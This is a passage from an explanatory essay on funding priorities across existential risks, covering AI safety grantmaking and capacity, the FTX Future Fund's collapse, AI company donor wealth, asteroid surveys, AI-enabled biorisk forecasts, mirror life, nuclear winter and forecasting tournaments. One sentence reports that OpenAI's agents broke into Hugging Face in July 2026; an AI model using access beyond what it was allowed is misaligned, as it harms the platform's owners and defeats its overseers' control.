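Growth in AI safety funding can greatly reduce the case for favoring AI over nuclear risk. Ord rated the risk from AI a hundred times as high as the risk from nuclear war. As a rough calculation, if both fields were equally tractable with logarithmic returns, and philanthropists gave AI safety $100 million a year and nuclear risk $40 million, the next philanthropic dollar would do 40 times as much good in AI. If AI safety received $1.6 billion a year instead, the next dollar would do 2.5 times as much good there. Ord thought either of his risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, so that advantage is too small to settle which field should get the next grant.

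### People

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety also vary. In a 2025 analysis, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy. Commenting on lukeprog's post, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated this growth to about 1,400 people by May 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that McAleese's method missed staff at AI companies and academics whose research bears on safety, and that the true number was probably higher. Others estimated that the field had a few thousand people.

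The amount of money per person supports the higher headcounts. Grants of $1.6 billion shared among 1,400 people would come to more than $1.1 million each, and the average would be higher still among those who need grants, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments. Some of the money pays for computing power, events and work in later years. For example, Kairos, which trains newcomers to AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient to cover two years. Even so, such a high average is hard to explain unless 1,400 is too low.

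### What happened when FTX's money came and went

In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, and by the middle of the year it had committed more than $100 million. To spend so quickly, it ran an open call for applications and let over a hundred outsiders recommend grants. On 10 November, as FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

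If returns diminish, other funders should then have raised their funding bars, and they did. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote within days that less money overall meant a higher bar for grants aimed at the long-term future. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to such grants and resumed early in 2023 with a stricter standard. Some projects that would have won a grant in the summer of 2022 could no longer get one, even though they had not changed.

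How much stricter the standard should have been depends on the Future Fund's share of the total and on η, the exponent that sets how steeply returns diminish. Suppose a field receives $200 million a year and a newcomer adds $100 million. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), the marginal value falls by a third, then rises by half if the newcomer leaves. At η = 0.5, the fall is 18% and the rise 22%. Funders who had counted on $1 billion from the newcomer would have set their standard far too low.

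The timing makes the episode an imperfect test. Open Philanthropy's main donors also lost heavily in 2022 as Meta shares fell, so it would probably have raised its bar for grants anyway. ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the collapse, and many more people wanted to work on AI safety afterwards. A larger supply of good projects also raises the bar, because a fund with a fixed budget can be more selective.

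Both pressures affected the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. In 2023 its managers published a set of invented but representative applications and showed which ones they would fund if they raised various amounts over the next six months. They reported receiving more and better applications than in the previous three years but unusually few donations, and said they would have to raise their bar for funding substantially unless donors gave more.

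The account was also meant to show that an extra donation pays for the best application the fund would otherwise have rejected. Donors often mistakenly judge a fund by its average grant or its most successful ones, which it would have made anyway. The application that an extra donation pays for may be weak when the fund has plenty of money, but nearly as good as the average grant when money is short. A fund can therefore best show how much it needs money by publishing a description of the last few applications it turned down.

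### Guesses at what another billion dollars would do

The LessWrong post estimated that another $1 million for AI safety nonprofits in 2026 would reduce the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, by about 1.5 in a million. That is 15 basis points per billion dollars, or about $67 million per basis point. The 2021 forum post that tried to set a price for existential risk accepted $100 million per basis point, so these grants would still be worth making by that standard.

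Future AI systems may be able to do safety research themselves, and philanthropists could spend much larger sums on the computing power to run them during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The author also estimated that this would lower the risk of takeover by about 4 basis points per billion dollars, or one basis point per $250 million, and thought the rate might hold for tens of billions. At that rate, $30 billion would lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points. The author thought investing the money well beforehand might raise the rate to 10 basis points per billion.

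These are one person's guesses. The author called the estimate for computing power "very unstable" and said money might not buy usable computing power at the critical time. The figures also concern takeover, which is narrower than existential risk, and the post gave little explanation of how the author reached them.

If the guesses were right, nonprofits would be a better use of money than computing power only up to a certain level of funding. Another LessWrong post earlier in 2026 estimated that doubling spending would roughly halve marginal effectiveness, as logarithmic returns (η = 1) predict. Nonprofits would then fall from 15 basis points per billion to 4, the rate for computing power, when their funding reached about $6 billion a year. If η were 0.5 instead, they would fall to that rate at about $22 billion a year.

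The author of the mid-2026 post estimated that funding AI safety nonprofits until the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. The calculation starts with spending of $1.5 billion a year, which grows 1.6 times a year while the money set aside for it doubles each year:

> cost in today's money = $1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion

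The result depends almost entirely on how much faster the investments grow than spending. If spending grew 1.8 times a year, the cost would be about $14 billion. If spending grew as fast as the investments, the cost would keep rising until superintelligence arrived. Few investments double every year, and readers of the post questioned whether funds could sustain exceptional returns while investing much more money. The claim that $7 billion is enough is therefore much weaker than the $1.6 billion estimate for 2026.

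### Money promised by AI companies' owners

Donors expect far larger sums from the AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, in a sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic shares could reach charity. The company has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. Staff have pledged shares, and the company matches each share given with up to three more. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their holdings. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

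| Source | Approximate value | What has to happen before charities receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has yet to set a timetable for grants |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | $70 billion | Most staff have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and then someone has to choose recipients |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | Founders have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, and can change their minds |
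| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 | The foundation has to turn part of its stake into cash and choose recipients |

The first two rows use Anthropic's share price of $87.64 on 23 November. They add up to about $144 billion, down from $156 billion a few days earlier, when the price was near $95. Each $1 fall in the share price lowers this total by about $1.6 billion, as much as all AI safety nonprofits are expected to receive in 2026.

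Very little of this wealth is available for grants yet. According to a LessWrong writer who drew partly on private information, staff sold about $5 billion of shares in a sale before the listing, but their donor-advised funds could sell only $250 million. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. Canelakes notes that these funds have no minimum annual payout, so even shares that staff have irrevocably given away may take years to reach a working charity.

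Spending is smaller still. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year. One compiler of AI safety funding data guessed that about $250 million of the year's total would go to AI safety. Anthropic's large commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, $200 million for research on AI and jobs, and $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits, none of which is aimed at existential risk. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to recipients including a food bank and a shelter.

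Estimates of how much of the money will go to AI safety are largely guesswork. The mid-2026 LessWrong post assumed that founders owned 10% of Anthropic, staff about a quarter and investors most of the rest. Its guess was that 17% of the founders' shares and 14% of the staff's would go to good work on AI safety, and that a small group of investors would add a little more. Together these came to about 7% of the company, or roughly $105 billion at the listing valuation. The post predates Anthropic's announcement of its Public Benefit Fund. A reader who favours pausing AI development expected most of the donations to go to the kind of uncontroversial safety research that AI companies already do, and thought this would do little to prevent extinction.

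According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope to benefit from the same donors, and Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expects considerably more money for such work. One animal charity's director said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Diversifying may be hard, though, because founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies, as The Next Web points out. FTX's collapse ended the Future Fund's grants, and a fall in AI shares would reduce all three of these sources at once, though probably not to nothing.

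### Why a field can't spend all its money at once

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can spend well in a given period with the people and organisations it has. If a donor doubles a research group's budget overnight, the group still needs time to recruit, train and manage the extra staff. Until then, it can save the extra money, pay more for the same work, or hire people it would previously have rejected.

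AI safety funders say their tightest limit is the number of people who can choose grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are perhaps 30 to 60 such people worldwide. If they direct $1.6 billion a year, each is responsible for roughly $27 million to $53 million on average. Similarly, lukeprog said that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that hiring one fewer person usually leaves that much money unspent for another year.

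Part of the reason is that grantmakers do more than read applications. They also identify gaps, find someone to start an organisation that could fill one, and help that person get going. lukeprog thought the field needed dozens of new projects, including more specialised third-party auditors and better technology for verifying agreements. Helping to start new projects takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing an existing grant, but it can bring benefits years later. Coefficient helped to start Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and still funds it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI called on, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

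Founders are also scarce, although lukeprog thinks grantmakers can find more by searching longer. Experienced managers may be the hardest to find. Coefficient has hired people straight from university who soon directed large sums, but it can take on only so many before it needs more senior staff to supervise them. This shortage of managers may explain why organisations say they can't find people while applicants complain of repeated rejection.

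Abramovitch doubted that more grantmakers are the answer. He compared his estimate of 1,400 people in the field with about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each. He thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals, and suggested that some grantmakers do direct work instead. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the people who matter are those who could join the field if someone funded them, and nobody has counted those. Abramovitch was unconvinced and argued that a surplus of money is a reason for talented people to start projects, because another grantmaker would only add to the competition for the few good projects that exist.

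Funders could also spend faster by examining each grant less closely. In a comment on the same post, Hazell said AI safety funders already seemed to him less rigorous than a year earlier. Less scrutiny is likely to let through more weak projects, and some that do harm. The Future Fund's reliance on outside recommenders carried the same risk, and the fund collapsed before anyone could learn how well its quicker methods worked.

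Capacity barely limits some kinds of spending. One forum writer argued that mass media and movement building could absorb billions of dollars immediately, because broadcasters and campaign firms already exist. The writer cited a spring 2026 poll in which voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. But advertisements that are easy to buy may not lower the risk, and a very large campaign could provoke opposition that a small one would not.

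Political backlash is a particular danger when the money comes from AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation could portray such a campaign as a company's attempt to get rules that suit it, even if the rules are sensible. Bankman-Fried's fraud has already damaged effective altruism's reputation. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, acknowledged the movement's name had "a lot of baggage". As political spending grows, each new dollar may increase opposition as well as support, so additional spending could eventually do more harm than good while research grants remained useful.

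Charities can sometimes build the capacity to use more money before it arrives. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, so it can't pay people without one. KSL reports that it secured investment in 2026 for a supply chain that could provide many more phones, at about $15 each. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is training researchers and managers, which takes years longer than shipping phones.

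### Telling saturation from a shortage of people

If a field has unspent money, it may be saturated, meaning that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Or it may have many good projects that nobody has had time to assess or start. The two cases look alike from outside, but a donor should leave a saturated field and help an understaffed one recruit.

An exchange below lukeprog's post shows how to distinguish them. The writer Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient needed more grantmakers when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He had himself served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which moves millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. lukeprog offered several reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

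- It is seeking other funders so as not to depend on Coefficient.
- It could do some good with more money, but too little to meet Coefficient's funding bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't afford to reassess every organisation every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to assess.

Only the second group is evidence of saturation. The first means that the field is short of independent funders, so a dollar from a small donor could be worth more to the organisation than another dollar from Coefficient. The last two mean that the field is short of evaluators. Other donors would learn far more from a count of a funder's refusals and delays in each group than from its published budget.

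Another way to find out whether a field is short of evaluators or close to saturation is to add evaluators. If the new grantmakers soon find projects that meet the existing bar, and those projects later do as well as earlier ones, the field was short of evaluators. If they have to lower the bar to spend their budgets, it is close to saturation. Raising salaries can similarly show whether money can relieve a shortage of staff. It can if higher pay attracts capable people from other work, but if it only moves people from one safety group to another, the field spends more without getting more done.

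The value of another grantmaker can be estimated in the same units as a grant. If a new grantmaker moves $30 million a year that nobody else would have moved, then at the LessWrong guess of 15 basis points per billion dollars, each year's grants would remove 0.45 basis points of takeover risk. But if the money would have been spent a year later anyway, the grantmaker contributes only the benefit of spending it a year sooner. The estimate also assumes that the added projects are as good as those now funded at the margin, and the fastest way to move an extra $30 million is to accept worse ones.

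## How and why estimates of a risk change

The comparisons so far have mostly varied funding while holding each risk fixed, but estimates of the risks change too. An estimate may change because the world has become more or less dangerous, as when a war starts or a new technology spreads. It can also change because researchers have learned more about a risk that has stayed the same, or because people have reduced a risk by working on it.

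Funders need to know why an estimate changed, because the same change can call for opposite decisions. Suppose the estimated risk from artificially made viruses halves in five years. If research has shown that such viruses are harder to make than people thought, funders can move some of their money elsewhere. If the estimate fell because companies that sell synthetic DNA began checking their customers' orders, ending support for those checks could bring the risk back. If it fell because a hostile government closed a weapons programme, the next government might reopen it.

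### Asteroids: a lower estimate from better knowledge

Before astronomers had catalogued many asteroids, they could estimate the danger only from how often impacts had happened. Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* puts the average interval between impacts by asteroids at least 1 km across at about half a million years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) compares Ord's estimates based on this long-run average with his post-survey estimates for the next century.

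| Diameter of asteroid | Chance of impact per century, from the long-run average | Chance in the next century, after the surveys | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 24 times |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million | 100 times |

The surveys lowered these estimates by improving what astronomers know about asteroids, not by changing the asteroids' orbits. Astronomers have tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across and found none that will hit Earth this century, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from those they haven't found. If about 4% are missing, the estimate should fall by a factor of about 24, as it did. Astronomers have probably found all the asteroids over 10 km across, and the remaining risk from that group mostly reflects doubt about whether they have. Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose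 no threat to Earth for at least 1,000 years* describes a thousand-year projection for known asteroids about a kilometre or more across. The most dangerous had a 0.00151% chance of passing closer than the Moon in that time, and its chance of hitting Earth is lower.

The surveys could also have raised the estimate. On Ord's figures, they had about a 1 in 5,200 chance of finding an asteroid 1 to 10 km across on course to hit Earth within a century. An impact would then have been almost certain unless someone deflected the asteroid. If they found none, the estimated risk would fall to about 1 in 120,000. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 1 in 5,000. The same principle applies to any research, so a funder who expects a study to lower their estimate on average should lower it before the study begins. The surveys were worth paying for because they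 had a small chance of giving a warning in time to act.

Newberry estimates that the surveys cost about $600 million. He assumes that the impact of an asteroid 1 to 10 km across would kill 1.9 billion people and that early detection would give a 5% chance of preventing those deaths. On these assumptions, the surveys cost about $31,600 per life saved in expectation. He estimates that finishing the search would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life, but this calculation omits the 5% assumption. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, roughly 48 times the cost per life of the earlier surveys.

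The count is much less complete for smaller asteroids. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats* lists 863 known near-Earth asteroids over 1 km and 10,909 of at least 140 metres. According to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*, astronomers have found about 43% of the roughly 25,000 objects over 140 metres. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of them by 2020. The magazine also reports a NASA estimate that over 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids are known, but given these counts, that can be true only of the largest ones.

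NASA's next survey will use NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch in 2027. NASA JPL's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* says the telescope should find at least two thirds of the objects over 140 metres within five years. The Planetary Society expects it to help reach the 90% target within ten years, compared with about thirty years at the present rate. Asteroids of that size are very unlikely to end civilisation, so finding them will do little to lower existential risk. Comets will remain a problem because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are hard to detect. Ord estimates that a catastrophic comet impact is about as likely as one from an undiscovered large asteroid.

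### AI and human-caused epidemics

New technology can raise the risk itself, and forecasters can try to estimate the effect in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, and then how that chance would change if AI systems reached particular levels of ability.

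| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The two safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing model restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, they remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. The estimate would stay low only if the safeguards stayed in place, so a fall of this kind would be a poor reason to stop funding them.

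Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the panel's reasoning, that result should have raised its estimate of the annual risk to 1.5%.

A later panel gave a much lower figure. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the o3 result. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is between different groups, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that funders shouldn't automatically adopt a forecast made for a hypothetical case once the case becomes real.

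Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the result of a randomised trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in building a virus, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists overestimated both groups the most, and superforecasters were closest.

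Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because the trial tested only one step towards an epidemic and used AI models from the summer of 2025. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The trial also provided experimental evidence on a subject where *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had found much of the research speculative or limited in its methods.

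None of these percentages is an estimate of existential risk. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but humanity has survived far worse. If novices could make influenza, the number of such outbreaks would rise much more than the chance that a skilled group creates something capable of ending civilisation. A fivefold rise in the risk of an outbreak therefore doesn't justify multiplying Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics by five.

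### Mirror life, a danger recognised late

An estimate can rise when researchers notice a danger that nobody had assessed, as happened with mirror life. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could attack them. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and argued that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

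Scientists warned about mirror bacteria after connecting existing knowledge of chemistry, immunology and ecology. Their understanding of the risk had changed, but no laboratory had suddenly become more dangerous. The warning may then have reduced the risk by persuading researchers to avoid work that could create the bacteria. If mirror bacteria never appear, a low estimate in the future could reflect that restraint rather than an error in the original warning.

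Adding a newly recognised danger to a list can also lead to double counting. Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Suppose someone who shares that estimate now gives mirror life a 1 in 300 chance, a number chosen only for illustration. If the unforeseen category already included mirror life, the estimate for the remaining unforeseen risks should fall from about 3.3% to 3%, and the total should stay the same. The total should rise only if the discovery suggests that hidden dangers are more numerous or worse than the person had assumed.

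### Nuclear risk since 2022

Many observers, including Ord, thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made nuclear war more likely. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites polls showing that the public grew more worried too. Just after the invasion, 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely, and two years later 67% did. The treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, as the Ukrainian magazine Фокус reported in *Огненные бури, черный дождь и голод*.

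Changes in expert estimates are harder to measure because successive surveys cover different events. Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. In a 2022 tournament, fewer experts and a different group of superforecasters had estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

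| Survey | Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million people killed by 2045 | 5% | 1% |

The 2024 question covers many more possible wars, because its threshold is 10 million deaths rather than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. Although it also covers a slightly shorter period, the superforecasters who answered it gave a lower probability, probably because the two groups held different views. Comparing their answers therefore gives little evidence about whether the risk rose between 2022 and 2024.

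Asking the same people how particular events would change their estimates is more useful. The median participant in the 2024 survey thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk and that Iran getting nuclear weapons would raise it by half, and gave each of these two events a 25% chance of happening by 2030. Many other events, such as a North Korean nuclear test or a summit between rival states, left the median forecast unchanged.

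Estimates should also fall when a feared event doesn't happen. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance of happening and would raise the experts' estimate from 5% to 10%, the estimate without an invasion must be about 3.3% for the weighted average to be 5%. If there has been no invasion by 2030, an expert who held these views should lower the estimate by about a third, even if nobody has done anything to make war less likely. This calculation is only approximate because it combines median answers to different questions, which may come from different people.

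### The dispute over nuclear winter

The existential risk from nuclear war also depends on how likely a war is to end in extinction or permanent collapse. That likelihood depends largely on nuclear winter. Fires in bombed cities might lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot could block sunlight for years, cool the Earth's surface and ruin harvests even in countries far from the fighting.

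Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much would get there, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025). University researchers and civilian government scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in playing down effects that would make a first strike look self-defeating. Laboratory scientists have suggested that their civilian colleagues have political motives. These possible motives are a reason to examine the assumptions on both sides, but they are not evidence about how high smoke would rise.

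The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not endorse an estimate of the cooling. Its committee noted that many earlier studies had modelled tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now possess, and that some had assumed a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee also found large gaps in knowledge about how modern cities burn. It judged the uncertainty relatively greater for fires and smoke, and for the effects on ecosystems and society, than for other steps.

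Recent studies that predict severe effects from nuclear war often assume how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which is the disputed step. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a University of Exeter model of a nuclear war on the Russia–Ukraine border. The model predicts average cooling of about 1 °C across the northern hemisphere in the first year, with falls of up to 5 °C in Russia, and disruption lasting about six years. But it assumes that 5 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, so it doesn't test whether a real war would put that much there.

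Estimates of deaths also depend on how people respond to failed harvests. SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* describes a 2022 study in which more than 5 billion people could starve in the worst case. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term toll will depend heavily on whether people can adapt, for example by producing foods that need less sunlight. Even 5 billion deaths would leave billions alive, so estimating existential risk also requires judging whether the survivors could rebuild.

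Better knowledge of soot could greatly change estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war, even if the chance of war stayed the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a large nuclear war this century and a 1 in 50 chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 0.1%. If researchers found that little soot would reach the stratosphere and lowered the second number to 1 in 500, the risk would fall to 0.01%. In 2027, a United Nations panel is due to publish a study of the effects of nuclear war.

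### What the 2022 tournament found

Well-informed people can examine the same risk for months and still disagree widely. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. The institute encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. It defined extinction strictly, as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

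| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Both groups ranked AI first, but experts ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war, while superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war seven times as high as the risk from engineered pathogens. Which risk a funder ranks second could therefore depend on which group's estimates it uses.

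Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates of AI risk. In a follow-up project in 2023, the institute chose 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk and had them discuss their reasons in depth. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side understood the other's arguments better, but little of their disagreement was about anything they expected to learn in the next few years.

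Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with results on 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

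These errors are some reason to give superforecasters' views on AI less weight, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone can misjudge how quickly AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it. Across all 38 questions, which included climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended existing trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

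There is a little evidence about longer-term forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects. But countries have acquired nuclear weapons several times, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

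Later estimates for AI remain close to or above those of the tournament's experts. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. This outcome is broader than extinction alone, so a median of 5% doesn't show that researchers had become more worried since the tournament. The difference between the two wordings is also a reason not to read much into small changes from one survey to the next.

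### How far a new estimate should move a ranking

A funder who already has an estimate should usually combine it with a new one. Suppose the two measure the same risk and their errors are independent. Estimates of existential risk tend to be wrong by factors of three or ten, so it makes sense to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more certain estimate:

> log(combined) = (1 − w) × log(prior) + w × log(new)
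>
> w = s²(prior) ÷ [s²(prior) + s²(new)]

Here the prior is the funder's earlier estimate, s is the uncertainty of each estimate (its standard deviation on a base-10 logarithmic scale), and w is the weight on the new estimate. If the prior is 1%, the new estimate is 10%, and both are equally uncertain, then w is 0.5 and the combined estimate is the square root of 1% × 10%, or about 3%.

| Uncertainty of the new estimate | Weight on the new estimate | Combined figure |
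|---|---|---|
| Half that of the prior | 0.8 | 6.3% |
| Equal to that of the prior | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| Twice that of the prior | 0.2 | 1.6% |

If another risk is estimated at 5%, replacing the prior with the new estimate would move this risk from second place to first. Combining them would do so only if the new estimate were much more reliable.

The combined figure is a median, but expected value depends on the mean, which is higher because of the small chance that the risk is very large. If each estimate has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the prior with a median of 1% has a mean of about 1.9%. After the update, the median is 3.2% and the mean is 4.4%. The mean rises by a factor of 2.3, while the median rises by a factor of 3.2, because the update also reduces the uncertainty. The calculation works best for small risks, because a logarithmic scale allows probabilities above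 100%.

Averaging can also be the wrong method. The estimate of 1 in 120,000 for large asteroids already includes all the evidence behind the earlier 1 in 5,000, so it should replace that figure. If the world has changed since an estimate was made, the funder should adjust the estimate before averaging. A 2021 estimate of nuclear risk, for example, predates the invasion of Ukraine. And if a new report reaches 10% by repeating the arguments behind an estimate the funder has already used, it adds very little and should get little weight.

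The right way to combine conflicting estimates depends on why they differ. If the tournament's 3% and 0.38% for AI are equally noisy estimates of the same risk, averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.1%. But the two groups may have opposite views of how AI works, with one of them roughly right. In that case, a funder who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, about 1.7%, because that is the expected risk.

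### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The risk ranked highest on a list is likely to be overestimated. Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of 1%, and assessors estimate each one separately with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. The highest estimate will typically be around 6% by chance alone. A funder who chose that risk would mistakenly think it was unusually large because its estimate had the largest upward error.

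Economists and decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It still applies when the true risks differ. A risk can rank first because it is large or because its estimate is too high, and usually both are true of the top-ranked risk. Longer lists and noisier estimates make the overstatement worse.

The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards a reasonable starting point, using the formula above, before comparing them. Noisier estimates should shrink more, which can change the ranking. Suppose the starting point for two risks is 1%, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. An assessor puts the first risk at 10%, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the second at 5%, with a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude. After shrinking, the estimates are about 1.6% and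 3.6%, so the second risk now ranks higher.

The starting probability is a judgement, and a poor choice can lead people to overlook a real danger. Asteroids and advanced AI have little in common, so there is no obvious reason to start with the same probability for both. The choice matters little for asteroids, because the surveys are precise enough to outweigh almost any starting probability. The evidence on AI is weak, so someone who starts at 0.1% can read the same arguments as someone who starts at 10% and still rank the risk far lower. A funder can test for selection error more directly by asking a second team to re-estimate the top few risks without seeing the first team's numbers. If the top risk ranked first mainly by chance, its new estimate will tend to be lower.

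## Why a larger risk is not always a higher priority

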